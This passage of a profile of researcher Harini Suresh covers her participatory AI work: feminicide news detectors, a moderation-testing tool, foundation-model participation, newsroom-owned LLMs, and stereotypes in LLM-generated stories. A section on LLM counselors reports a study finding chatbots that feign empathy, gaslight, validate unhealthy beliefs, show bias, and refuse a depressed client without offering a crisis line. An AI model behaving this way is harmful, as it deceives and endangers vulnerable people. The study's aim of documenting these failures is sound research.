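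The two labels allowed three designs. A "joint" model learns directly whether both labels apply. A "hybrid" model multiplies the probabilities from two separate models. A "contextual hybrid" does the same but trains the feminicide model only on articles about police violence (or, for SBI, on Indigenous-related news). This follows a basic rule of probability, in which the vertical bar means "given":

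P(police violence and feminicide) = P(police violence) × P(feminicide | police violence)

The plain hybrid leaves out the "given", so it doesn't account for any difference in how journalists write about women killed by police and women killed by partners. In the hybrids, word counts were enough to recognize police violence or Indigenous-related news. To recognize a female victim, the team used a pretrained language model that represents whole passages, because word counts alone can fail to distinguish a woman who was killed from a woman who killed someone.

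| | AAPF: AUC | AAPF: relevant in top 100 | SBI: AUC | SBI: relevant in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.913 | 97% | 0.941 | 96% |
| Hybrid | 0.931 | 96% | 0.954 | 95% |
| Contextual hybrid | 0.944 | 99% | 0.959 | 97% |

The contextual hybrid did best on these measures, but only by a small margin. Among the top 50 articles, the joint model did slightly better for AAPF (100% relevant against 98%) and equally well for SBI. The new data probably mattered more than the design, though the team did not measure their effects separately.

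Cross-validation was the first of three planned stages of evaluation. In the second, the researchers ran the contextual hybrids on live news in December 2021 and read the articles they returned. In about two and a half weeks, AAPF's model returned 37 articles, 12 of which described Black women killed by police. SBI's model returned 20 articles in two weeks. Of these, 17 concerned missing and murdered Indigenous people, and 10 described specific cases.

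These results were much better than in the pilot but far below the 97% to 99% in the table, because relevant articles are rare in the daily news. About a third of the articles in the team's datasets were relevant, whereas almost none in the daily news are. Rare cases had limited Suresh's ventilator predictions in the same way. The team added 30 of AAPF's false alarms to the data and retrained the model. Its cross-validation score dropped because the dataset was now harder, but it made fewer new mistakes on live news, so choosing the model with the best cross-validation score would have been wrong.

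Neither stage measured how many relevant stories in the live news the models missed. This matters most for SBI, because most of the team's positive examples were stories that journalists had explicitly presented as part of the crisis of missing and murdered Indigenous women. Such a model can easily miss a story that leaves out the victim's identity, and official counts and ordinary searches are likely to overlook the same case. For AAPF, the team did not label race, because it is hard to infer from most articles and tools for guessing it raise ethical problems. The model therefore had no direct way to learn to select cases of Black women, which the group wanted.

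In the third stage, activists were to use the new models in their own work for two months and report back each week. Suresh describes this stage in the dissertation as still under way, so the partners' published judgments concern the 2021 pilot, not the models built in response to it. Both organizations stayed with the project and spoke at one of its public events. The tools also led to workshops on labeling news about feminicide, which Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reimagining Data Work*.

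Suresh and colleagues call this kind of long partnership "participation as justice", a term from earlier work by Sloane and others, and distinguish it from consulting people at a few points or using their data without paying them. The long partnership mattered in the pilot because a single consultation before launch would not have revealed that one model served some groups and failed others. This approach also takes a lot of resources. The project was about to add 20 more organizations, and Suresh expected that some would need their own models.

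### Letting communities test a model

Many institutions will download a model instead of building their own, and will have to decide whether it suits them. In *Kaleidoscope*, Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) designed a tool for that decision and tried it on content moderation, the removal of comments that break a community's rules. A comment banned in one of Reddit's more than two million forums, called subreddits, may be welcome in another.

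A user of Kaleidoscope starts with a few real comments, expands them into a larger set that represents a concept, and tests a model on that set. In the team's example, a user worries about abuse of moderators in the news subreddit. Searching for "mods" brings up comments in three clusters, and the user picks the hostile ones. A language model converts each comment into a list of numbers. The tool averages the lists for the chosen comments and retrieves other comments whose lists are close to that average. These include complaints about censorship that never use the word "mods". After four or five rounds, the user has 187 comments and specifies that the model should flag them. Detoxify, a widely downloaded moderation model trained on Wikipedia comments, flags only 34.2% of them.

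Users can also test how predictions change when they alter every comment in a set, for instance by replacing one word with another. This isolates the effect of the edit but can produce unnatural sentences. Alternatively, they can compare two sets of real comments, which is more realistic but makes it harder to tell what caused a difference.

Ten Reddit users and three moderators tried the tool for about an hour each, using comments from a subreddit they knew. They took 3 to 12 minutes to build a set of comments, which held 122 on average. Searching often changed their idea of the concept they were looking for. One participant who set out to collect racist comments found that open insults differed from racism expressed in long arguments, and made a set for each.

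The tests exposed weaknesses that would not show up in an overall score. Adding "Yes, I'm gay" to harmless comments raised the predicted probability of removal by 26.2% for Detoxify and 52.4% for a second model trained on tweets. Another participant found that swapping "gay" for "trans" in homophobic attacks made no significant difference, yet the model was 25.3% less likely to flag real transphobic attacks than real homophobic ones.

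Some participants reached conclusions specific to their community. A user of the movies subreddit found that the model caught 98% of personal attacks but only 8% of comments about piracy. He doubted the model would suit that subreddit but thought it could help another one he moderated, where most removed comments were plain insults.

Other conclusions were stronger than the evidence supported. A moderator was delighted that the model flagged a little under two-thirds of comments accusing posters of inventing their stories. But a model that flagged every comment would score 100% on that test, so the result means little without a matching test on harmless comments. Participants mostly made tests of this simple kind. They also tended to add whole clusters after skimming them, so some sets probably contained comments that did not belong.

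The choice of comments can change the result a lot. When the researchers tested whether Detoxify would flag political comments, which the humor subreddit bans, it missed 66% of a set they built with Kaleidoscope, 80% of a set found by searching for politicians' names, and 86% and 99% of two sets generated from sentence templates. The team thinks 66% best reflects real comments in that subreddit. That is plausible, but the researchers chose which comments to include, and Detoxify would catch more comments in a set with more insults.

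The tool works poorly for subjects that a community rarely discusses. One participant wanted positive discussions of LGBT people from the humor subreddit, but the search kept shifting toward negative ones. The study did not follow anyone who went on to adopt or reject a model, so it cannot show whether the tests led to better decisions.

### The dissertation

Suresh presented this work at her thesis defense, which MIT announced as *Context and Participation in ML*, on January 20, 2023, and submitted the dissertation five days later. In it, she describes the harms of ML as "a failure to consider context". By context she means the place, people and institutions in which a finished system is used. Developers choose data, labels and measures of success without knowing enough about this context, and the finished product then hides those choices from the people it affects.

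Her examples include risk scores that influence prison sentences and diagnostic models that learn from records of a condition doctors often miss, both of which also appear in her work with Guttag. In the dissertation, she uses the seven sources of harm from that work as a guide to where such choices enter.

The dissertation offers two responses. A team that controls the whole process can design the system with the people concerned, as in the feminicide project. If the model already exists, better tools can help people judge it for themselves, as the heartbeat interface and Kaleidoscope were meant to do.

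The 2021 pilot is the best evidence for Suresh's claim, because the same English model, with the same accuracy, helped one group and wasted another's time. But the claim applies better to harm caused by ignorance than to harm caused by conflicting interests. A company may understand how its system affects people and still profit from it. Suresh acknowledges this in the chapter on stakeholders, warning that people in power tend to support goals that serve their interests, and that interpretability tools will meet their standards unless people with opposing interests help design them. Her partners in the feminicide project had little reason to disagree with the researchers about its purpose. The dissertation does not test whether the same methods would work with an institution that stood to lose from the work.

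## Cornell and Brown, 2023 to 2026

As a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, Suresh studied the limits of participation in "general-purpose" AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center. Her partners in the feminicide project could help choose the data, labels and tests, but people who use ChatGPT or live with its effects have no such role, and the companies that build such systems have little reason to offer them one. Her co-authors included Emma Pierson of Cornell Tech and Karen Levy of Cornell University.

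In September 2023, Brown CS announced that Suresh would join as an assistant professor the following fall. Her group, the DISCO Lab, studies participatory AI, how people resist centralized systems, including by collecting counterdata, and how to evaluate a model together with the people and institutions around it. She is also a core faculty member of Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR) and a Trustworthy AI Fellow of the Computing Research Association. Her Brown faculty page lists two courses for 2026–27, an introduction to sociotechnical systems and human-computer interaction in the fall and Critical Data and Machine Learning Studies in the spring.

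### Who can shape a general-purpose model

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as a large language model (LLM), that others adapt to many uses. Its developers cannot know in advance everyone it will affect. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Suresh, Tseng and colleagues asked whether the people affected can still have a real say in the model.

They reviewed existing attempts to involve outsiders and graded them on a four-level scale that Fernando Delgado and colleagues had proposed. In consultation, developers ask people what they prefer. In inclusion, people discuss particular design choices. In collaboration, they help create the options, and in ownership, they shape the whole process.

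| Attempt | What outsiders do | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with human feedback | Crowd workers say which of two outputs is better, and developers use the answers to adjust the model | Consultation |
| Public rulesets | About 1,000 US adults propose and vote on principles for a model made by Anthropic | Inclusion in who takes part, consultation in what they can decide |
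| Red teaming | Outside experts try to make the model fail | Between consultation and inclusion |
| Efforts in one field | Health workers and people who have given birth draft guidelines for maternal health | Mostly inclusion |

Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. The first is corporate control. Companies answer to shareholders, usually deny liability for what others do with their models, and risk public criticism if they give advocacy groups a formal role. They also decide which contributions count. Anthropic, for example, kept the principles that most people supported and dropped controversial ones, such as those on whether the model should put individual or collective good first.

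The second reason would still hold if a university or an open-source community ran the model. People know most about their own circumstances, but a model meant for everyone needs rules that apply everywhere. A high-school teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but she has much less basis for telling a developer whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions".

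The review shows that hardly anyone had got past the ceiling by 2024. The clearest exception was UbuntuAI, an exploratory plan for African artists to build a dataset of their work and license it to AI companies, but it covered only one group and one kind of data. The stronger claim, that the ceiling is inherent, depends on the two reasons rather than the review.

Suresh and colleagues therefore proposed moving most participation out of the base model, which they call the foundation layer. Above it they add a "subfloor" of shared data, adapted models, audits and rules for a whole field, such as health care. Nonprofits, unions or local governments would own the subfloor. The top layer, the "surface", is a single tool in a particular place.

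One of their hypothetical cases is software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. The software must handle many dialects and accents, but a single clinic has too few recordings of the rarer ones. At the subfloor, patient organizations would pool recordings from their communities and name the risks that worry them most. An organization in a mainly Black community might contribute recordings of African American Language and ask for checks on maternal health. The organizations would use the pooled recordings to adapt a shared speech model, then audit it for the risks they had named. At the surface, each hospital's patients and staff would decide whether they wanted the tool, test it on local needs, and let individuals opt out. The team suggests a rule for a health care subfloor that models should not repeat known biases in assessing pain, the problem that first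 led Suresh to work on fairness.

Critics object that participation can be a token gesture or a way to get free work out of people, which they call "participation-washing". Mushkani (2026) also notes this concern in *Voices in the Loop*, which maps participatory AI projects. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, quotes a warning about participants who "do not have any say in how their participation affects the system".

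Suresh and colleagues accept much of this. They write that powerful companies could co-opt a subfloor, that one with a very broad remit could concentrate power again, and that participation takes time from people who may have little to spare. They reply that a subfloor represents many people at once, so developers would find it harder to ignore, and that communities must remain free to refuse a model altogether.

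The reply is more convincing about refusing a tool than about influencing the base model. A hospital can decline a tool without anyone's permission, but if a subfloor's members want the base model changed, they have to bargain with its developer. They must stick together to do so, and Suresh's next project suggested that would be difficult.

### A language model owned by journalists

AI companies trained LLMs on news organizations' articles, often without payment, which gives those organizations an unusual claim on the companies. In *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025) asked what it would take for journalists to run their own LLM. Suresh and the other researchers worked with a senior product manager at a national news organization. They first planned to build a working demonstration, then realized they did not know what would persuade newsrooms to join.

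The researchers interviewed 20 people, including reporters, editors, labor organizers and executives, from large and small newsrooms. Each saw an invitation to join an invented "Newsroom Tooling Alliance", whose members would pool their archives to build a shared model. The researchers told them the alliance was fictional and asked what was wrong with the plan.

The study's title comes from a participant who contrasted "happy talk" with "an ownership stake in the work that you're producing". Participants wanted credit and a share of revenue in proportion to their contributions. They also wanted to keep sensitive material out of the pool, as investigative reporters already do when they share documents, and they expected people with journalism experience to lead the project.

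Money was a major obstacle. OpenAI had signed licensing deals with large publishers such as News Corp and Condé Nast, and one participant asked whether the alliance could pay as much for the same data. Small newsrooms had no such offers and could gain the most from shared technology. The publishers with the most valuable archives therefore had the most reason to stay out, or to leave once a technology company approached them.

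Participants also raised problems inside the alliance, asking whether a large publisher should get more votes than a small one and what would happen if one newsroom strongly opposed another's use of the model. A participant from a unionized newsroom warned that joining could "organize workers against each other" if it conflicted with their contracts. Many feared that any automation, whoever owned it, would eventually eliminate jobs. Some doubted that an alternative could perform as well as commercial models.

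These answers are good evidence of what would worry newsrooms but weaker evidence of how many would join, because nobody had to commit data or money. The team also recruited through professional networks, and many participants held leadership positions.

On April 30, 2026, Suresh, Emily Tseng and two other members of the team brought about 40 journalists, researchers and organizers to Brown to continue the discussion. In *Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms* (2026), published by Brown University's CNTR, the event's organizers describe interest in more modest tools, such as LibreChat, an open-source chat interface that a newsroom can connect to its own archive, and treat newsroom-owned models as a longer-term possibility. A newsroom using LibreChat can choose the tool's instructions and sources but has no say in how a company trained the underlying model.

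Unions have won some control over AI without owning any technology. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, told the workshop that the union had secured AI provisions in 67 collective agreements. Many newsroom policies also bar AI from writing stories for the public. Participants welcomed its help with large data releases and records requests, but they found it hard to draw a line between these uses because research and writing often overlap.

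### Language models as counselors

Suresh also joined a study, led by Zainab Iftikhar at Brown, of LLMs that users had instructed to act as therapists. Many people had adopted this use before any professional body had approved it. Earlier work had found that such instructions improved the models' clinical performance. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the models' behavior also met ethical standards.

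From May 2023 to October 2024, Iftikhar observed seven peer counselors from an online support platform. They had trained in techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps people question unhelpful thoughts. The counselors wrote instructions for several LLMs, tried them on themselves in 110 sessions, and discussed the results in 60 group meetings.

Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. To create them, the team took public transcripts of clients talking to human counselors and asked an LLM to write the counselor's replies. This avoided exposing anyone in distress to an untested chatbot. But the clients had been answering a human, so the psychologists could not see how the clients would have responded to the LLM.

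The team grouped the problems into 15 kinds of violation under five themes and compared them with professional codes, mainly the American Psychological Association's.

| Theme | Violations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Rigid methods; dismissing lived experience | Calling very different thoughts "black-and-white thinking" |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Talking too much; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; gaslighting | Telling a user that their own actions contributed to their mental health problems |
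| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand; posing as a companion | "Oh, dear friend. I see you" |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender, cultural and religious bias | Flagging messages about female perpetrators but not male ones |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Relying on users to notice mistakes; mishandling crises; missing its own limits; abandoning users | Refusing to help a lonely, depressed client without giving a crisis line |

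A better model might avoid some of these failures, such as leaving out the number of a crisis line. Better wording would not fix deceptive empathy, though, because the practitioners objected to an LLM saying "I understand" on the grounds that it has no self that could understand. Yet one psychologist said that a chatbot refusing to continue should do so "with empathy and compassion", and it is hard to see how a chatbot could meet both demands.

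Iftikhar and colleagues identified kinds of ethical violation by chatbots, but did not measure how often each occurs or compare the LLMs with human counselors, who also make mistakes. Their research supports a narrower claim than the one in the headline of Brown University's *New study* (2025), that chatbots "systematically violate" ethical standards. They note that they used one platform and one style of therapy, that all three psychologists lived in the same country, and that they did not involve patients. They tested models that users had given instructions, not models that developers had trained further for therapy.

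The models the team tested are also old: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku. The newest came out more than two years ago, so the study doesn't show how current chatbots behave.

*When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) reports violation rates for seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models in a Chinese setting. Violations concerning competence and referral appeared in 15% of first replies but in 62% of scenarios overall. For confidentiality and privacy, the rates were 12% and 51%. Testing only the first replies would have missed most of these problems.

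### Labels for news about violence

Suresh had learned from the feminicide project how much depends on who labels the data. AI companies often outsource that work to poorly paid contractors who have no say in what the labels mean. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Suresh and colleagues describe workshops in which journalists and activists labeled news about gender-related violence together. The researchers wanted to see whether AI could help reporters cover such violence more responsibly, and they left open whether AI should have any role. The first workshop took place in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

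Discussion brought out differences that isolated workers could not have talked through, but a dataset still needs some common labels. The team found it had to limit how much context to consider and work toward a "tactical consensus". Payment was also awkward, because the researchers wanted to compensate people for difficult work without turning a partnership into a transaction.

### Stories about people from other countries

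In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (2026), Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues looked for stereotypes in very short LLM-generated stories. They define "Global Majority" as the 135 members of the Group of 77, a United Nations bloc of developing countries. One reason for the study was a US government pilot in which immigration officers trained by interviewing AI-generated refugees.

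The team began with 500,000 stories that other researchers had collected from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2. Half came from prompts that described an unequal relationship, such as an American doctor treating a patient. In those stories, the LLMs gave a non-US nationality to the weaker character 8,919 times and the stronger one 145 times, a ratio of 61.5 to 1.

The prompts had already made the stronger character American, so that ratio is less damning than it sounds. The kinds of weaker role are more revealing. For India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine, 59% of all characters were new employees learning from an American software developer. For a group of eight countries that included Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and Nigeria, 57.5% were patients of an American doctor. In one story, a boy who has just moved from Mexico needs an American classmate's help in Spanish class.

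Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether an LLM simply favors whichever nationality the prompt names. They asked GPT-4.1 Nano for 292,500 stories, 1,500 for each of 195 countries, with the stronger character coming from that country. Only 172 stories gave the weaker character a different nationality. Of these, 21 were among the 1,500 stories with a stronger American character, a rate of 1.4%, compared with about 0.05% for all other countries. This suggests a specifically American pattern, though the evidence is only 21 stories from one small model.

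The newer model or the reworded prompts may have reduced the problem by more than half, although the team concluded that changing models had made little difference. The team based this on the 1.8% rate for American stories in the first dataset, which includes the half of the stories with no unequal relationship. The second study left such stories out, and among comparable stories the earlier rate was about 3.6%.

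Nguyen and colleagues used only English prompts and American models. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) studied more than 650,000 stories from 23 leading LLMs in 10 languages. They found that harmful stereotypes persisted and usually varied with the language of the prompt, which a study in English alone would miss.

### Views on AI risk

In 2023, an interviewer for Brown CS asked Suresh whether it was daunting that such a new field had to be so aware of its potential for harm. She replied, "I don't know that it is", and pointed to the long history of auditing airplanes and medical devices. She said machine learning differs from them in important ways, but researchers could adapt parts of that work to its new risks.

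In the counseling study, Iftikhar, Suresh and their co-authors apply this idea by suggesting that lawmakers could require certification for mental health chatbots, perhaps modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process for medical devices, with regular audits and penalties. A 510(k) application normally shows that a device is equivalent to one already on the market, but it is unclear what a chatbot counselor would be equivalent to. The team also mentions a stricter approach, Illinois's HB1806, which bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own or conducting therapy directly with patients.

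Suresh's other work focuses on harms people already face and on who controls the technology. According to the DISCO Lab, she and Michelle Ding presented a workshop paper in 2025 on the limits of technical measures against AI-generated intimate images of adults made without their consent. One question in the report on the 2026 newsroom workshop is how workers and the public might shift the "concentration of power" in AI.

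In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh and colleagues write that hype about artificial general intelligence leads developers to ask people about risks far from their own lives. They recommend starting from the problems those people have now. This advice concerns how to involve the public and leaves open how likely the more distant risks are. Suresh takes no position in the paper or the 2023 interview on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
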